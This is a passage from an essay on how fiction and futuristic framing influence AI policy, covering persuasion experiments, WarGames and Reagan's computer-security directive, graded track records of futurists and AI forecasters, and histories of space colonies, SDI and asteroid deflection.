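Ashkinaze and colleagues ran a similar experiment about cuts to science funding, with 1,007 people. The personal story made the danger feel closer by almost exactly as much as in the satellite experiment, but it raised support for funding by only 0.16 compared with a fixed story and by a statistically insignificant 0.10 compared with unrelated writing. The researchers had expected a weaker result on a more partisan subject. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) tested AI-written letters from the future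 on 1,654 American parents, with some letters presented as the work of the parent's own child. Similarly, the letters increased concern for future generations compared with a factual climate report but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations.

Telling people that a danger will arrive sooner may not change what they want from government either. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment in which Anil Menon and a colleague told some Americans that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, others 2030, and others 2060. According to ScienceBlog, most of the 2,440 participants didn't change their minds about what the government should do.

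*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports the experiment whose story most resembles an AI race. Only 42 people, recruited from an online discussion group, estimated the chances of cooperation between the United States and China. About half of them first imagined being president and learning that China had achieved an AI breakthrough. They gave higher estimates than the others, by a margin that chance would produce about one time in 25. The frightening story seems to have made cooperation look more likely, but the result needs to be tested with a much larger sample.

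### What people can imagine

Fiction might affect policy without changing anybody's opinion, by depicting some futures in detail and not others. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students of non-technical subjects at universities in Budapest, 30 in 2021 and 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and 30 in 2024 and 2025. They asked each student to imagine a very bad future and a very good future involving AI and robots, however unlikely. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the student really expected. They then compared how fully and vividly the students described the bad and good futures.

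The students imagined bad futures easily, often with plots such as a civil war between humans and robots. About a third just named a film and assumed the interviewer would understand; one answered, "Like the Matrix!" Their good futures were mostly short lists of conveniences, such as robots washing the dishes, or general hopes for better healthcare. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the *AI futures imagination gap*.

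Most of the students saw the stories as exaggerations of real problems, not as forecasts, and placed the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. Yet 50 of the 60 mentioned science fiction without being asked, including seven of the eight who said it hadn't influenced them. The students interviewed after ChatGPT appeared relied less on films and more on their own experience. This gives some support to the suggestion, drawn from Drezner's argument, that people use fiction mainly when they have nothing else to go on.

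Interviews like these can't show that films cause the gap. Disasters may be easier to describe than contentment whether or not anybody has filmed them, and one student remarked that a world where everyone is happy has less potential for drama. Researchers could test the cause by showing some people detailed stories of good futures and checking whether the gap narrows. Vicsek and Pinter also asked about whole futures, not policies, so it is only a guess that people who can picture a robot war in detail will think first of remedies designed for one.

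Some opponents of strict AI regulation argue that decades of films about murderous machines have biased the public against AI, and that lawmakers should allow for this before they pause AI development or require licenses for it. The evidence that films have had this effect is weak. Pooled experiments show that films can shift attitudes, but Young and Carpenter found no effect of film reminders on the general public. Films can also make robots seem less strange. In an experiment by Appel and coauthors, people who watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role understood such robots more clearly afterward than people who watched a different film. The argument also works equally well against other preferences, since films that made people too afraid of AI may also have made them too confident that a hero will stop it in time. The practical objections to these policies, such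 as the concern that a temporary ban may be hard to lift, don't depend on films and deserve an answer either way.

### Reagan and *WarGames*

Governments are harder to study because researchers can't randomly assign leaders to watch particular films. Carpenter notes in *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus* that researchers have seldom used observational data to study the link between popular culture and international policy. She did so by interviewing leading campaigners against autonomous weapons and attending their events. The journalist Fred Kaplan describes the best-known case involving a head of government, from 1983, in his book *Dark Territory* (2016).

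On Saturday, June 4, 1983, President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David. In the film, a teenager uses his home computer and a telephone line to break into a military system and almost starts a nuclear war. The following Wednesday, Reagan met advisers and members of Congress at the White House to discuss nuclear missiles and arms talks. He described the plot and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether this could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. Studies and meetings between agencies followed. On September 17, 1984, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, which set a national policy for protecting government computers and communications and gave the director of the National Security Agency a central role in carrying it out.

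Given the sequence of events, the film almost certainly prompted the question. The question brought a technical subject to the president's attention and required a general to answer. But the record can't show that the directive depended on the film.

Specialists had been warning about the problem for years. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had described the dangers of networked computers in 1967 and later advised the writers of *WarGames*. The Defense Department had opened a computer security center in 1981, and the new directive replaced President Carter's 1977 directive on protecting communications. In the summer of 1983, news reports revealed that young people from Milwaukee had broken into dozens of computer systems, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. This was itself a focusing event, and it came after Reagan's question but before he signed the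 directive. The NSA also stood to gain authority. All three rival explanations therefore have some support, and the film may only have hastened a policy that was already likely.

WarGames drew attention to a diagnosis that its writers had checked with an expert, but it had little influence on the remedy the government chose. In the film, the world survives because the computer plays tic-tac-toe against itself until it learns that nuclear war has no winner. Reagan's officials set up committees and standards and gave the NSA a new role. Congress later disagreed with part of this, and in the Computer Security Act of 1987 it gave responsibility for most civilian government computers to the National Bureau of Standards instead of the NSA.

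### Support for one remedy or a choice between several

Hoes and Gilardi's and Kestin and Soares's published results are mainly about how dangerous people think AI is. Young and Carpenter measured opposition to one kind of weapon, and Ashkinaze and colleagues measured support for one cause at a time. None of these results can show whether a story makes people prefer a film-like remedy to a more mundane one.

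Suppose a film raises support for an AI off switch from 60% to 70%, and support for mandatory incident reports from 50% to 65%. The switch's lead would fall from 10 points to 5. A researcher who asked only about the switch would conclude that the film had won viewers over to it, and would miss the larger gain for the less dramatic proposal.

Asking about several remedies is therefore an improvement, even when people rate each one separately. Menon and his colleague did this with limits on automation and funding for AI research, among others. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment planned for 1,500 people and registered in June 2026, uses videos and separately measures support for redistribution, AI regulation and taxes on capital. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured support for slowing AI development separately from support for banning the most advanced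 systems, because people may favor both to some degree. Separate ratings are a reasonable way to record opinions, but a government with limited money and time has to choose among policies, and people who support all of them may make very different choices when they can't have every one.

Researchers could easily test this directly. They could show one group a film scene about a dangerous AI and give another a factual account of the same danger, then ask everyone to divide a fixed budget among an off switch, inspections, incident reports and leaving things as they are. The film would have changed people's choice of remedy if its viewers gave the off switch a larger share, but only their view of the problem if they just wanted a larger budget.

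## How accurate have futurists' forecasts been?

The case for a futuristic policy usually begins with a forecast, so people may judge the policy by how reliable such forecasts have been. Several researchers have checked old forecasts and found that professional futurists and science-fiction writers got between 3% and about 50% right, depending partly on how strict the grading was. These forecasters mostly expected too much change, while AI forecasters have recently expected too little.

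### Hit rates

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each one on a scale from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). An innovation passed if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% did.

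The experts gave their best ratings to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and lasers. They gave their worst to forecasts of human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and cheap missile defense. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, so the other fields must have averaged below 45%. Kay (1998) had similarly concluded in *The future is not what it used to be* that anyone who extended the trends of the 1960s would have overestimated change in materials, transport, medicines and ways of life, and underestimated it only in electronics.

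It is hard to say whether 45% is a good score because, as Muehlhauser (2016) points out in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, nobody asked other experts in 1967 about the same innovations. But he thinks Kahn and Wiener were far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their list. They also gave a second list of 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range is odds of five to one in favor, or 83%. If everything on the first list was likelier than everything on the second, each of the 100 innovations should have had a better than 83% chance.

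Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that AI could make this the most important century in human history, wanted to know how well thoughtful people who aren't professional forecasters predict the future. He asked the research group Arb Research to score Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. All three were famous for entertaining stories, so choosing them didn't favor people who had become famous for correct forecasts. Arb searched about a third of their nonfiction, ignored their fiction, and graded the forecasts it found. The table shows the forecasts from Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that looked at least 30 years ahead, and its last column adds a stricter calculation.

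| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, ignoring ambiguous and near misses | Share right, counting them as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964 Asimov correctly forecast that by 2014 people would read documents on their phone screens, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. He wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Arb marked forecasts as difficult if they went beyond the trends of their time. Asimov got 10 of 21 difficult forecasts right and Clarke 14 of 24, slightly better than their overall rates, while Heinlein got 1 of 17. These numbers are small, and the graders had to guess how surprising each forecast had once been. Still, Asimov's and Clarke's difficult forecasts seem to have been no less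 reliable than their others.

Karnofsky calls the overall record fine. In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, the report on Arb's work, Leech (2022) says the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either."

The software engineer Dan Luu judged futurists much more harshly in 2022. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their forecasts exactly as written. Ray Kurzweil, who forecasts accelerating technological progress, got 7% right, the physicist Michio Kaku 3%, and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. Several others were too vague to score or wrote mostly about dates still to come. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50% by the same standard on nine forecasts he made in 2004, mostly about his own industry. Luu thinks Yegge did better because he understood his subject in detail, whereas the futurists applied one or two big ideas to everything. But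 Luu picked Yegge from memory as someone with a good record, which he admits could bias the comparison.

### How the grading changes the verdict

Two graders scored Kurzweil's forecasts very differently. Peter Diamandis, who founded an organization with him, put his accuracy at 86%, counting 115 of 147 forecasts as correct and another 12 as essentially correct because they were off by only a year or two. Luu checked the list Diamandis cited and found that 4 of the 59 forecasts he could rate were correct.

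Graders have to decide what to do with forecasts that are vague or almost right. Of Asimov's forecasts about what technology would be able to do, 11 were right, 4 were wrong and 8 were ambiguous or near misses. His accuracy is 73% if those 8 are left out, 48% if they count as wrong and 65% if each gets half credit. State of AI Report's *Predictions* page, where the report's authors grade their own annual forecasts, has one figure that counts only full hits and another that gives half credit for partial ones.

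Luu objects that Karnofsky used the most generous of these methods. He also found that Arb graded some statements as right even though they could hardly have been wrong, such as a claim that something "may well" happen. The second objection seems correct, because a forecaster who says "may" has taken no risk. The first is weaker, since a near miss can still be useful to someone making plans.

Measured accuracy also depends on which forecasts are counted. Luu notes that a futurist who makes 500 forecasts and advertises the 20 that came true will look gifted, despite a hit rate of only 4%. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his bets, but he mostly bet against other people's unlikely claims, so his record doesn't show that he can foresee large changes. A list of famous forecasts has a different bias, because famous forecasts are probably more extreme than most. AI Forecast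 Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the loudest public predictions about AI, and only one of the five settled by September 2026 had come true.

Some forecasts come true late. Albright's experts could rate an innovation "Not Yet," which counted against Kahn and Wiener. That is fair if the date was the point of the forecast. But if an engineer says a bridge will collapse within five years and it collapses after eight, the town was right to listen to her. A late forecast is harder to excuse when the forecaster keeps moving the date. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. By 2016 he was giving 2029 as the date, so the predicted date had slipped 18 years in 15 years.

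Karnofsky and Luu disagree less about the facts than about the standard for judging forecasts. Karnofsky accepts that many past futurists were overconfident, but denies that their forecasts were worthless, since people often get 40% to 50% of interesting forecasts right. He argues that a similar chance of being right would be enough to take the forecasts about AI seriously. Arb's data modestly support his view of past forecasts in the case of Asimov and Clarke, but they can't be used to determine how likely a particular forecast about AI is to come true.

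### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts about AI with 18 months of actual progress, up to October 2026. The general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also expected too little. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

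| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 (median) | AI solves an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054 | AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Most forecasters | By the end of 2026, AI can do tasks that take a person 3 hours, with 80% reliability | AI reached this in April 2026 |
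| Todd, August 2025 | AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| *AI 2027* | The largest AI company earns $38 billion, annualized, in September 2026 | Anthropic earned about $65 billion |

The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, and the one AI seems to have solved concerns the equations for flowing fluids. More than 1,000 researchers had answered the survey that put such a result three decades away. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving one of these problems, or substantially helping to, by 2040. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted this kind of progress. Gary Marcus, a prominent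 critic of AI companies, called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy."

An earlier tournament, held in 2022, gave similar results. Superforecasters and subject experts estimated how well language models would do on three tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the experts had assigned probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores that models actually achieved, while the superforecasters had assigned 9%, 7% and 20%. Yet the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions settled by mid-2025. The superforecasters' general skill evidently didn't carry over to AI.

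Forecasts about AI that sounded extravagant were therefore often more accurate than sober ones. One example is the scenario *AI 2027*, although it predicted faster progress overall than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed. In July 2026 they raised this figure to about 75%, which means that a year of predicted progress takes 16 months. A delay of four months per predicted year is a much smaller error than the 28 years by which researchers seem to have misjudged progress in mathematics.

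Some sober forecasts were accurate. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and there haven't been any. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers forecasts for a single year. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, but forecasters were 20 points too low on a test of hacking skill. Todd's results also come from one period of unusually fast progress. Test scores, revenue and mathematical proofs all advanced with it, so the many misses are more like one surprise than a dozen separate ones.

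Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether AI would keep improving at its new, faster rate or return to the old one, so he often guessed halfway between the two. He also misread small gains. He thinks progress follows a curve on which a rise from 2% to 4% on a test is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a low score that has just doubled may soon become a high one.

A forecaster needs to know what is driving a trend to judge whether it will last. Extending a fast trend worked for AI, but it's also how Kurzweil went wrong about life expectancy. He wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year. Luu puts the actual gain at 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and notes that much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up, which couldn't continue indefinitely.

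How futuristic a forecast sounds is a poor guide to its accuracy. A reader who dismissed every dramatic claim about AI in 2025 would have been badly wrong, as would a reader in 1967 who believed forecasts that people would be able to hibernate.

### Forecasts and remedies

Albright, Arb, Todd and Luu graded forecasts rather than proposed remedies. Luu left the physicist Stephen Hawking out of his review because Hawking's statements were "more suggestions as to what people should do than predictions." Hawking had said that people needed genetic engineering to keep up with computers, and settlements on other planets to protect the species. Leaving him out made sense in a review of forecasts, but a government deciding what to do would want to know how suggestions like his have turned out.

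The accuracy of a forecast about government action doesn't show whether the action would be wise. Albright's experts judged whether nuclear mining and cheap missile defense had arrived. Kahn and Wiener would have scored higher if some country had dug canals with nuclear bombs in the 1980s, even if doing so was unwise.

People often give forecasts and advice in the same sentence. One miss in the AI Forecast Ledger originated with AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon do the job better. The forecast was wrong, so following the advice would have left hospitals short of staff. Even if the forecast had been right, training fewer radiologists or teaching them to work with AI might have been better than training none. Similarly, the outcome of a bet like those Robin Hanson has made on automation can't show whether a guaranteed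 income is the right response to automation.

A parent who wants a serving robot for a school might correctly forecast that the lunch queue will double next year. That would make action more urgent, but a second server might still shorten the queue more cheaply than a robot. A good remedy can also prevent a forecast from coming true. If an engineer warns that a river will flood the town, and the town builds a wall that keeps the water out, someone who checks only whether the town flooded will count her forecast as a miss.

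A remedy involves a conditional forecast, such as "if the school hires a second server, the queue will be half as long." Researchers can check this directly only if the school hires the server, and even then they have to estimate how long the queue would have been without a second server.

Suppose a state requires off switches for AI systems, and accidents fall from 50 a year to 40. A similar state requires companies to report incidents instead, and accidents fall from 50 to 30. A third state changes nothing, and accidents fall from 50 to 42. Accidents would apparently have fallen by about 8 anyway, so the switches prevented about 2 a year and the reports about 12. Someone who looked only at the first state would credit the switches with preventing 10.

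Scoring remedies would therefore take more information than scoring forecasts:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The remedy as first proposed, with its date and the diagnosis behind it | Supporters could otherwise redefine it after seeing the results |
| The effect its supporters promised, with a size and a deadline | A vague promise can't fail |
| The alternatives available at the time, including leaving policy as it was | A remedy can work and still be the worst choice |
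| Who adopted it, and in what form | Legislatures often weaken or change a proposal |
| Results, costs and side effects, compared with similar places that chose differently | The problem might have shrunk or grown anyway |
| How futuristic it seemed to people who didn't know the results | Knowing that a remedy failed could make it seem more far-fetched |

The scorers would also need to start from every bill introduced in a legislature, not only the famous ones. Most of these proposals would have no results to grade because nobody adopted them, and this could distort the comparison. If legislators adopt a futuristic proposal only when the case for it is unusually strong, the futuristic proposals with results will look better than futuristic proposals in general. The scorers should report how many proposals of each kind legislatures never adopted, and look for small trials of those.

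## What became of earlier remedies that sounded futuristic?

Nobody has scored past policy remedies the way Luu and others scored forecasts. But space colonies, orbital missile defense, and asteroid deflection are three futuristic remedies with enough records to trace each from diagnosis to outcome. Because these cases are hand-picked, they can illustrate how such proposals fare but can't prove a pattern. Someone who wanted to make futuristic remedies look good could instead pick the communications satellite, which Arthur C. Clarke described in 1945 and which became an ordinary business within his lifetime.

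### Space colonies and power from orbit

In 1972 the Club of Rome, a group of business leaders and academics, published *The Limits to Growth*, which warned that population and industry would outrun the Earth's resources. Gerard O'Neill, a physicist at Princeton, thought people could escape these limits by moving into space. In 1969 he had begun calculating how to do it, "almost as a joke", as an exercise for ambitious first-year students.

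In *The Colonization of Space*, O'Neill (1974) described pairs of rotating cylinders, each about 4 miles wide and 16 miles long, with forests and rivers inside. Sunlight would provide the energy, and the rotation would replace gravity. A smaller first colony could house 10,000 people by 1988. He argued that colonies could solve at least five of the world's worst problems: poverty, pollution, crowding, the shortage of clean energy and the heating of the Earth by waste heat.

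The first colony would weigh 500,000 tons, and 98% of that would come from the Moon, where an electric launcher would throw ore into space. Rockets would carry the remaining 10,000 tons from Earth at $425 a pound. O'Neill estimated the total cost at $30.7 billion in 1972 dollars, compared with about $33 billion for the Apollo Moon landings. He wrote that he had aimed his first estimates at matching the cost of Apollo.

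The oil crisis, which began in October 1973, made energy an urgent political problem. By July 1975, when O'Neill testified to a House subcommittee (*Space Colonization and Energy Supply to Earth*, 1975), the colony's main product was electricity. Colonists would build solar power satellites, which collect sunlight in orbit and beam the energy to the ground as microwaves. The engineer Peter Glaser had proposed such satellites in 1968, and O'Neill now offered a cheaper way to build them. PRC's *A Survey of SPS* (1976) noted that the colony concept had first emphasized the population problem and now focused on energy. Supporters may keep a remedy while changing the problem it is meant to solve because the remedy is useful for several purposes. They may also have chosen the remedy before the problem, and O'Neill's story of how he began fits that explanation better.

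In his testimony, he dismissed nuclear power, fossil fuels and ground-based solar power in one paragraph. He also included a table comparing three designs in detail, all of them power satellites.

The idea got plenty of attention. *Time* told its readers not to dismiss it as a daydream, and O'Neill reported that more than 99% of the letters Princeton received were favorable. The government gave the research about $40,000 in 1975.

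#### What it would have cost

NASA's engineers and O'Neill soon had very different estimates of what the first colony would cost. *Building the Colony and Making It Prosper*, a chapter from a summer 1975 study run by NASA and Stanford University, gives one of them.

| Estimate | Cost of the first colony (billions of 1975 dollars) |
|---|---|
| O'Neill, 1974 | 33 |
| NASA's Marshall center, early 1975 | 200 |
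| Marshall center, April 1975, without unneeded rockets | 140 |
| O'Neill, July 1975 | 100, give or take 50 |
| NASA and Stanford summer study | 190.8 |
| Marshall center, quoted by PRC | 260 |

Most of the gap came from assumptions about daily life. O'Neill's first figure assumed that no workers would rotate home during construction, that the air would contain no nitrogen (which rockets would have to bring from Earth), and that crews would need few supplies.

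O'Neill told Congress that the benefits of the program would be 2.7 times its costs. The summer study found a ratio of 1.02. Both used an interest rate of 10%, and the choice of rate matters a great deal when the spending comes decades before the income. At 10%, a dollar earned in 20 years is worth 15 cents today, and at 8% it is worth 21 cents. Lowering the rate to 8% raised the study's ratio to 1.5. At 10%, though, even a small overrun would have pushed costs above benefits, and doubling the costs would have cut the ratio to 0.51.

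Overruns were likely because so much depended on rockets. The Space Review, an online magazine, puts launches at 50% to 65% of O'Neill's total. If launches make up a share s of the planned cost, and their price turns out to be k times the plan, the whole project costs

1 + s(k − 1)

times the plan. With s = 0.6 and k = 10, that is 6.4 times. The summer study expected the space shuttle to carry cargo for $440 a kilogram. Over its whole career the shuttle cost well over ten times as much, even after allowing for inflation.

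The study's section on alternatives covered only other ways of making power satellites, such as building them on Earth. The study used power plants on the ground only to set a price to beat, 1.41 cents per kilowatt-hour, which was its assumption for nuclear power.

#### The comparison with power on the ground

In 1977 the Department of Energy and NASA began a broader comparison, a three-year study of power satellites. It was based on a design with 60 satellites and a total output of 300 gigawatts, about half of US generating capacity at the time. Rockets would carry the parts up from Earth, and the design included no colonies.

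Argonne National Laboratory's *Assessment of a satellite power system and six alternative technologies* compared the satellites with solar plants on the ground, ordinary coal plants, plants that turn coal into gas, conventional nuclear reactors, breeder reactors and fusion. It considered health, environmental effects and institutions as well as cost. The Department of Energy's *SPS And 6 Alternative Technologies* (1981) assumed that the research and industry behind each technology would be ready when needed. This probably made the satellites and fusion look better than they should have, because they needed the most development.

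All six alternatives were large central power plants. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment therefore asked the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, a research group, to study rooftop solar panels. Furber reported in *Decentralized Photovoltaics* that homes could meet all their energy needs and have some left over if rooftop panels became as efficient as the satellites' panels were supposed to be and architects designed buildings to suit them.

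In *Electric Power from Orbit* (1981), a National Research Council committee of scientists and engineers then reviewed the government's work and advised spending nothing on developing power satellites for the next decade. The committee expected the full system to cost more than $3 trillion in 1980 dollars over about 50 years. It thought solar cells would cost at least 10 times the target, and more likely 50 times, and that launches to low orbit would cost two or three times the estimate. But it said such a system could work if cost were no object, and it recommended vigorous research on cheaper solar cells and rockets as part of other programs.

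The Office of Technology Assessment's *Solar Power Satellites* (1981) was less negative, concluding that too little was known to decide either way. It estimated that coal, conventional nuclear power, geothermal energy and ground-based solar power could together supply up to 20 quads of electricity in 2030 (a quad is a quadrillion British thermal units). The country would need satellites, breeder reactors or fusion only if demand exceeded that. Americans were using about 8 quads of electricity a year at the time and used about 14 in 2024.

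The Department of Energy requested no further funding for power satellites. Supporters thought the process had been unfair. L5 News' *Press Misinterprets NRC Report on SPS* complained that the government had called in the National Research Council only once its own study was turning out well for the satellites. Glaser (1981) objected that the council's press release would prejudice readers by opening with "It sounds like science fiction". He had a point, but the committee's objections to the cost don't depend on the press release. A decade later, according to ISU's *Space Solar Power Program* (1992), researchers in the field also considered the fleet planned in the 1970s too expensive a first step. Launches have since become much cheaper, but so have solar panels on the ground.

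O'Neill's proposal attracted attention years before anyone compared it with alternatives on Earth. But the comparison came before any large spending, so the mistake, if it was one, cost little money.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each deterred the other from attacking by threatening to retaliate. Many people thought it reckless to rely on this threat forever, and American planners worried that a surprise attack could destroy their missiles on the ground. On March 23, 1983, President Reagan proposed a defense that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". This led to a research program called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which its critics called Star Wars.

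#### The science-fiction writers

Some of O'Neill's admirers had already come to support the same remedy. Carolyn and Keith Henson founded the L5 Society in 1975 to promote O'Neill's space colonies. In 1976 Keith Henson pointed out, reluctantly, that solar power satellites could also run lasers to shoot down missiles. By 1979 he favored the idea and hoped military money would pay for settling space. In less than a decade, supporters had presented building in space as an answer to overpopulation, then to the energy crisis, and then to nuclear war.

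In January 1981, ten days after Reagan took office, the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle gathered about thirty people at the home of his fellow writer Larry Niven. *Space, The Crucial Frontier* (Gluckman, 1981) lists aerospace executives, consultants, writers and space activists among them. They called themselves the Citizens' Advisory Council on National Space Policy, and their members included Robert Heinlein and several former astronauts. That spring the council published a report presenting space as a solution to many American problems, including the threat of nuclear war. Pournelle said that Reagan's national security adviser, Richard Allen, passed it to the president. Heinlein wrote in a 1985 letter that the efforts of "a mere handful of us" had resulted in Reagan's speech.

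Historians don't believe him. McCray (2013), in *The Right(wing) Stuff*, knows of no evidence connecting Heinlein's advocacy to the speech, though he adds that former White House officials would have good reason not to admit that they listened to novelists. The Space Review's *Forces of darkness and light* summarizes an essay by Peter Westwick, who likewise found "no contemporary evidence" that the council played a direct part in the policy. Westwick gives more weight to better electronics, radar and infrared sensors, to arguments over where to base a new missile, and to moral pressure from Catholic bishops and the campaign for a nuclear freeze.

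Westwick thinks the space enthusiasts prepared the ground. They were among the first to argue publicly for missile defense in space. When the retired general Daniel Graham founded High Frontier in 1981 to lobby for it, he hired staff from the L5 Society who had experience with political campaigns and mailing lists. This is solid evidence that the enthusiasts influenced the lobbying, but it doesn't show that they influenced the president. The other evidence is weaker. A 1978 book on space settlement had predicted that lasers would make missiles "totally obsolete", but "obsolete" is an obvious word for a weapon that no longer works. Reagan had also acted in *Murder in the Air*, a 1940 film about a ray that disables aircraft, but nobody can now measure what that contributed.

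#### Nitze's tests

Unlike O'Neill's satellites, SDI was compared with the alternatives only after the commitment had been made. Reagan announced the goal, and officials then appointed panels to work out how to reach it. The panels had no instruction to choose among alternatives such as arms control, submarines that an enemy couldn't find, and better protection for missiles on land.

Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, partly made up for this in a speech in February 1985. He said that a defense would have to pass two tests before the United States deployed it. It would have to be *survivable*, meaning that an enemy couldn't easily destroy it. Satellites that the Soviet Union could shoot down would be worse than useless, because in a crisis they would tempt it to strike first. The defense would also have to be *cost-effective at the margin*, meaning that adding to it had to be cheaper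 than adding enough offense to overcome it. Otherwise, the Soviet Union would build more missiles.

The second test is hard for weapons in orbit. Satellites circle the Earth, so at any moment most of them are over the wrong place. Suppose that an attacker can add one missile to a launch site for a dollars, and that only one interceptor in n is within range of that site when the missiles rise. To stop the extra missile, the defender has to add about n interceptors at a cost of d dollars each. The defense passes only if

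n × d < a

If a missile costs $100 million and one interceptor in 50 is within range, each interceptor must cost less than $2 million, launch included. If the attacker can fool an interceptor with a cheap decoy, the limit is lower still.

Nitze's two tests compared a defense with the enemy's likely response, not with other ways of preventing nuclear war, so a defense could pass both and still be a poor choice. But they gave supporters a definition of failure in advance, which Reagan's speech had not. Reagan adopted the tests as policy, and in 1985 Congress made them legal conditions for deploying any system developed under the program.

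In 1987 the American Physical Society, the main professional body for US physicists, published a study of lasers and particle beams, the most futuristic part of the plan. One of the study's two chairmen, Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories, had also sat on the committee that reviewed power satellites. The physicists, who had access to classified information, concluded that every candidate weapon needed to improve its power and beam quality by a factor of 100 or more to merit serious consideration for missile defense. They estimated that learning whether such weapons could work and survive an attack would take at least another decade of intensive research. The study left out interceptors that destroy a missile by colliding with it, so it did not rule out missile defense altogether.

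The SDI organization spent $26 billion over ten years. It put more than a dozen spacecraft into orbit and advanced sensor technology, but the United States never deployed a defense in space. Supporters credit the program with pushing the Soviet Union toward arms control or bankruptcy. Historians dispute this, and it is not the benefit Reagan promised. The defense that the United States built in the 2000s consists of a few dozen interceptors in Alaska and California and is meant to stop a small attack.

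#### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a new missile shield for the whole country, later named Golden Dome, with some of its interceptors in space. In May 2025 he said it would cost $175 billion and take about three years. That month the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the space-based interceptors alone would cost $161 billion to $542 billion over 20 years, for a system able to stop one or two missiles from a country such as North Korea. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, later estimated that the whole program would cost $252 billion to $3.6 trillion, depending on how large an attack it has to stop.

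Technology has improved the case since the 1980s. The budget office calculated that cheaper launches had cut the cost of the smallest system from $264 billion to $161 billion. But they reduce d in the inequality without changing n, and Russia and China can still add missiles. Trump's order did not repeat Nitze's test of marginal cost. Harrison's estimates vary largely because of uncertainty about how much the other side will add, which is the question Nitze's test was designed to raise.

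### Deflecting asteroids

Astronomers who worked on asteroid impacts in the 1980s and early 1990s complained of a "giggle factor" when they raised the subject with officials. In 1994 astronomers around the world watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and leave marks as large as the Earth. In 1998 Hollywood released *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, and in both films astronauts plant nuclear bombs.

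The danger from asteroids is unusually clear. Some cross the Earth's orbit, and one of them may be on course to hit the Earth. Astronomers mostly wanted more telescopes. Edward Teller and Lowell Wood, weapons scientists who had championed a nuclear-powered laser for SDI, favored nuclear explosives to deal with them. The B612 Foundation, which former astronauts helped found, preferred gentler methods, such as a spacecraft that flies beside an asteroid for years and pulls it off course with its gravity.

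In 2005 Congress told NASA to report on the alternatives, both for finding asteroids and for diverting them. NASA published its analysis in March 2007, before anyone had committed to a method:

| Method | What NASA concluded in 2007 |
|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion near the asteroid | 10 to 100 times more effective than the non-nuclear methods |
| Nuclear explosion on or under the surface | Possibly more efficient, but more likely to break the asteroid apart |
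| Crashing a spacecraft into it | The most mature method, and good enough for some cases, especially small solid asteroids |
| Slow pushing or pulling | The most expensive and least ready, and often in need of years or decades |

The comparison partly supported the films. Nuclear explosives were the most powerful option, but detonating them below the surface, as both films showed, carried an extra risk.

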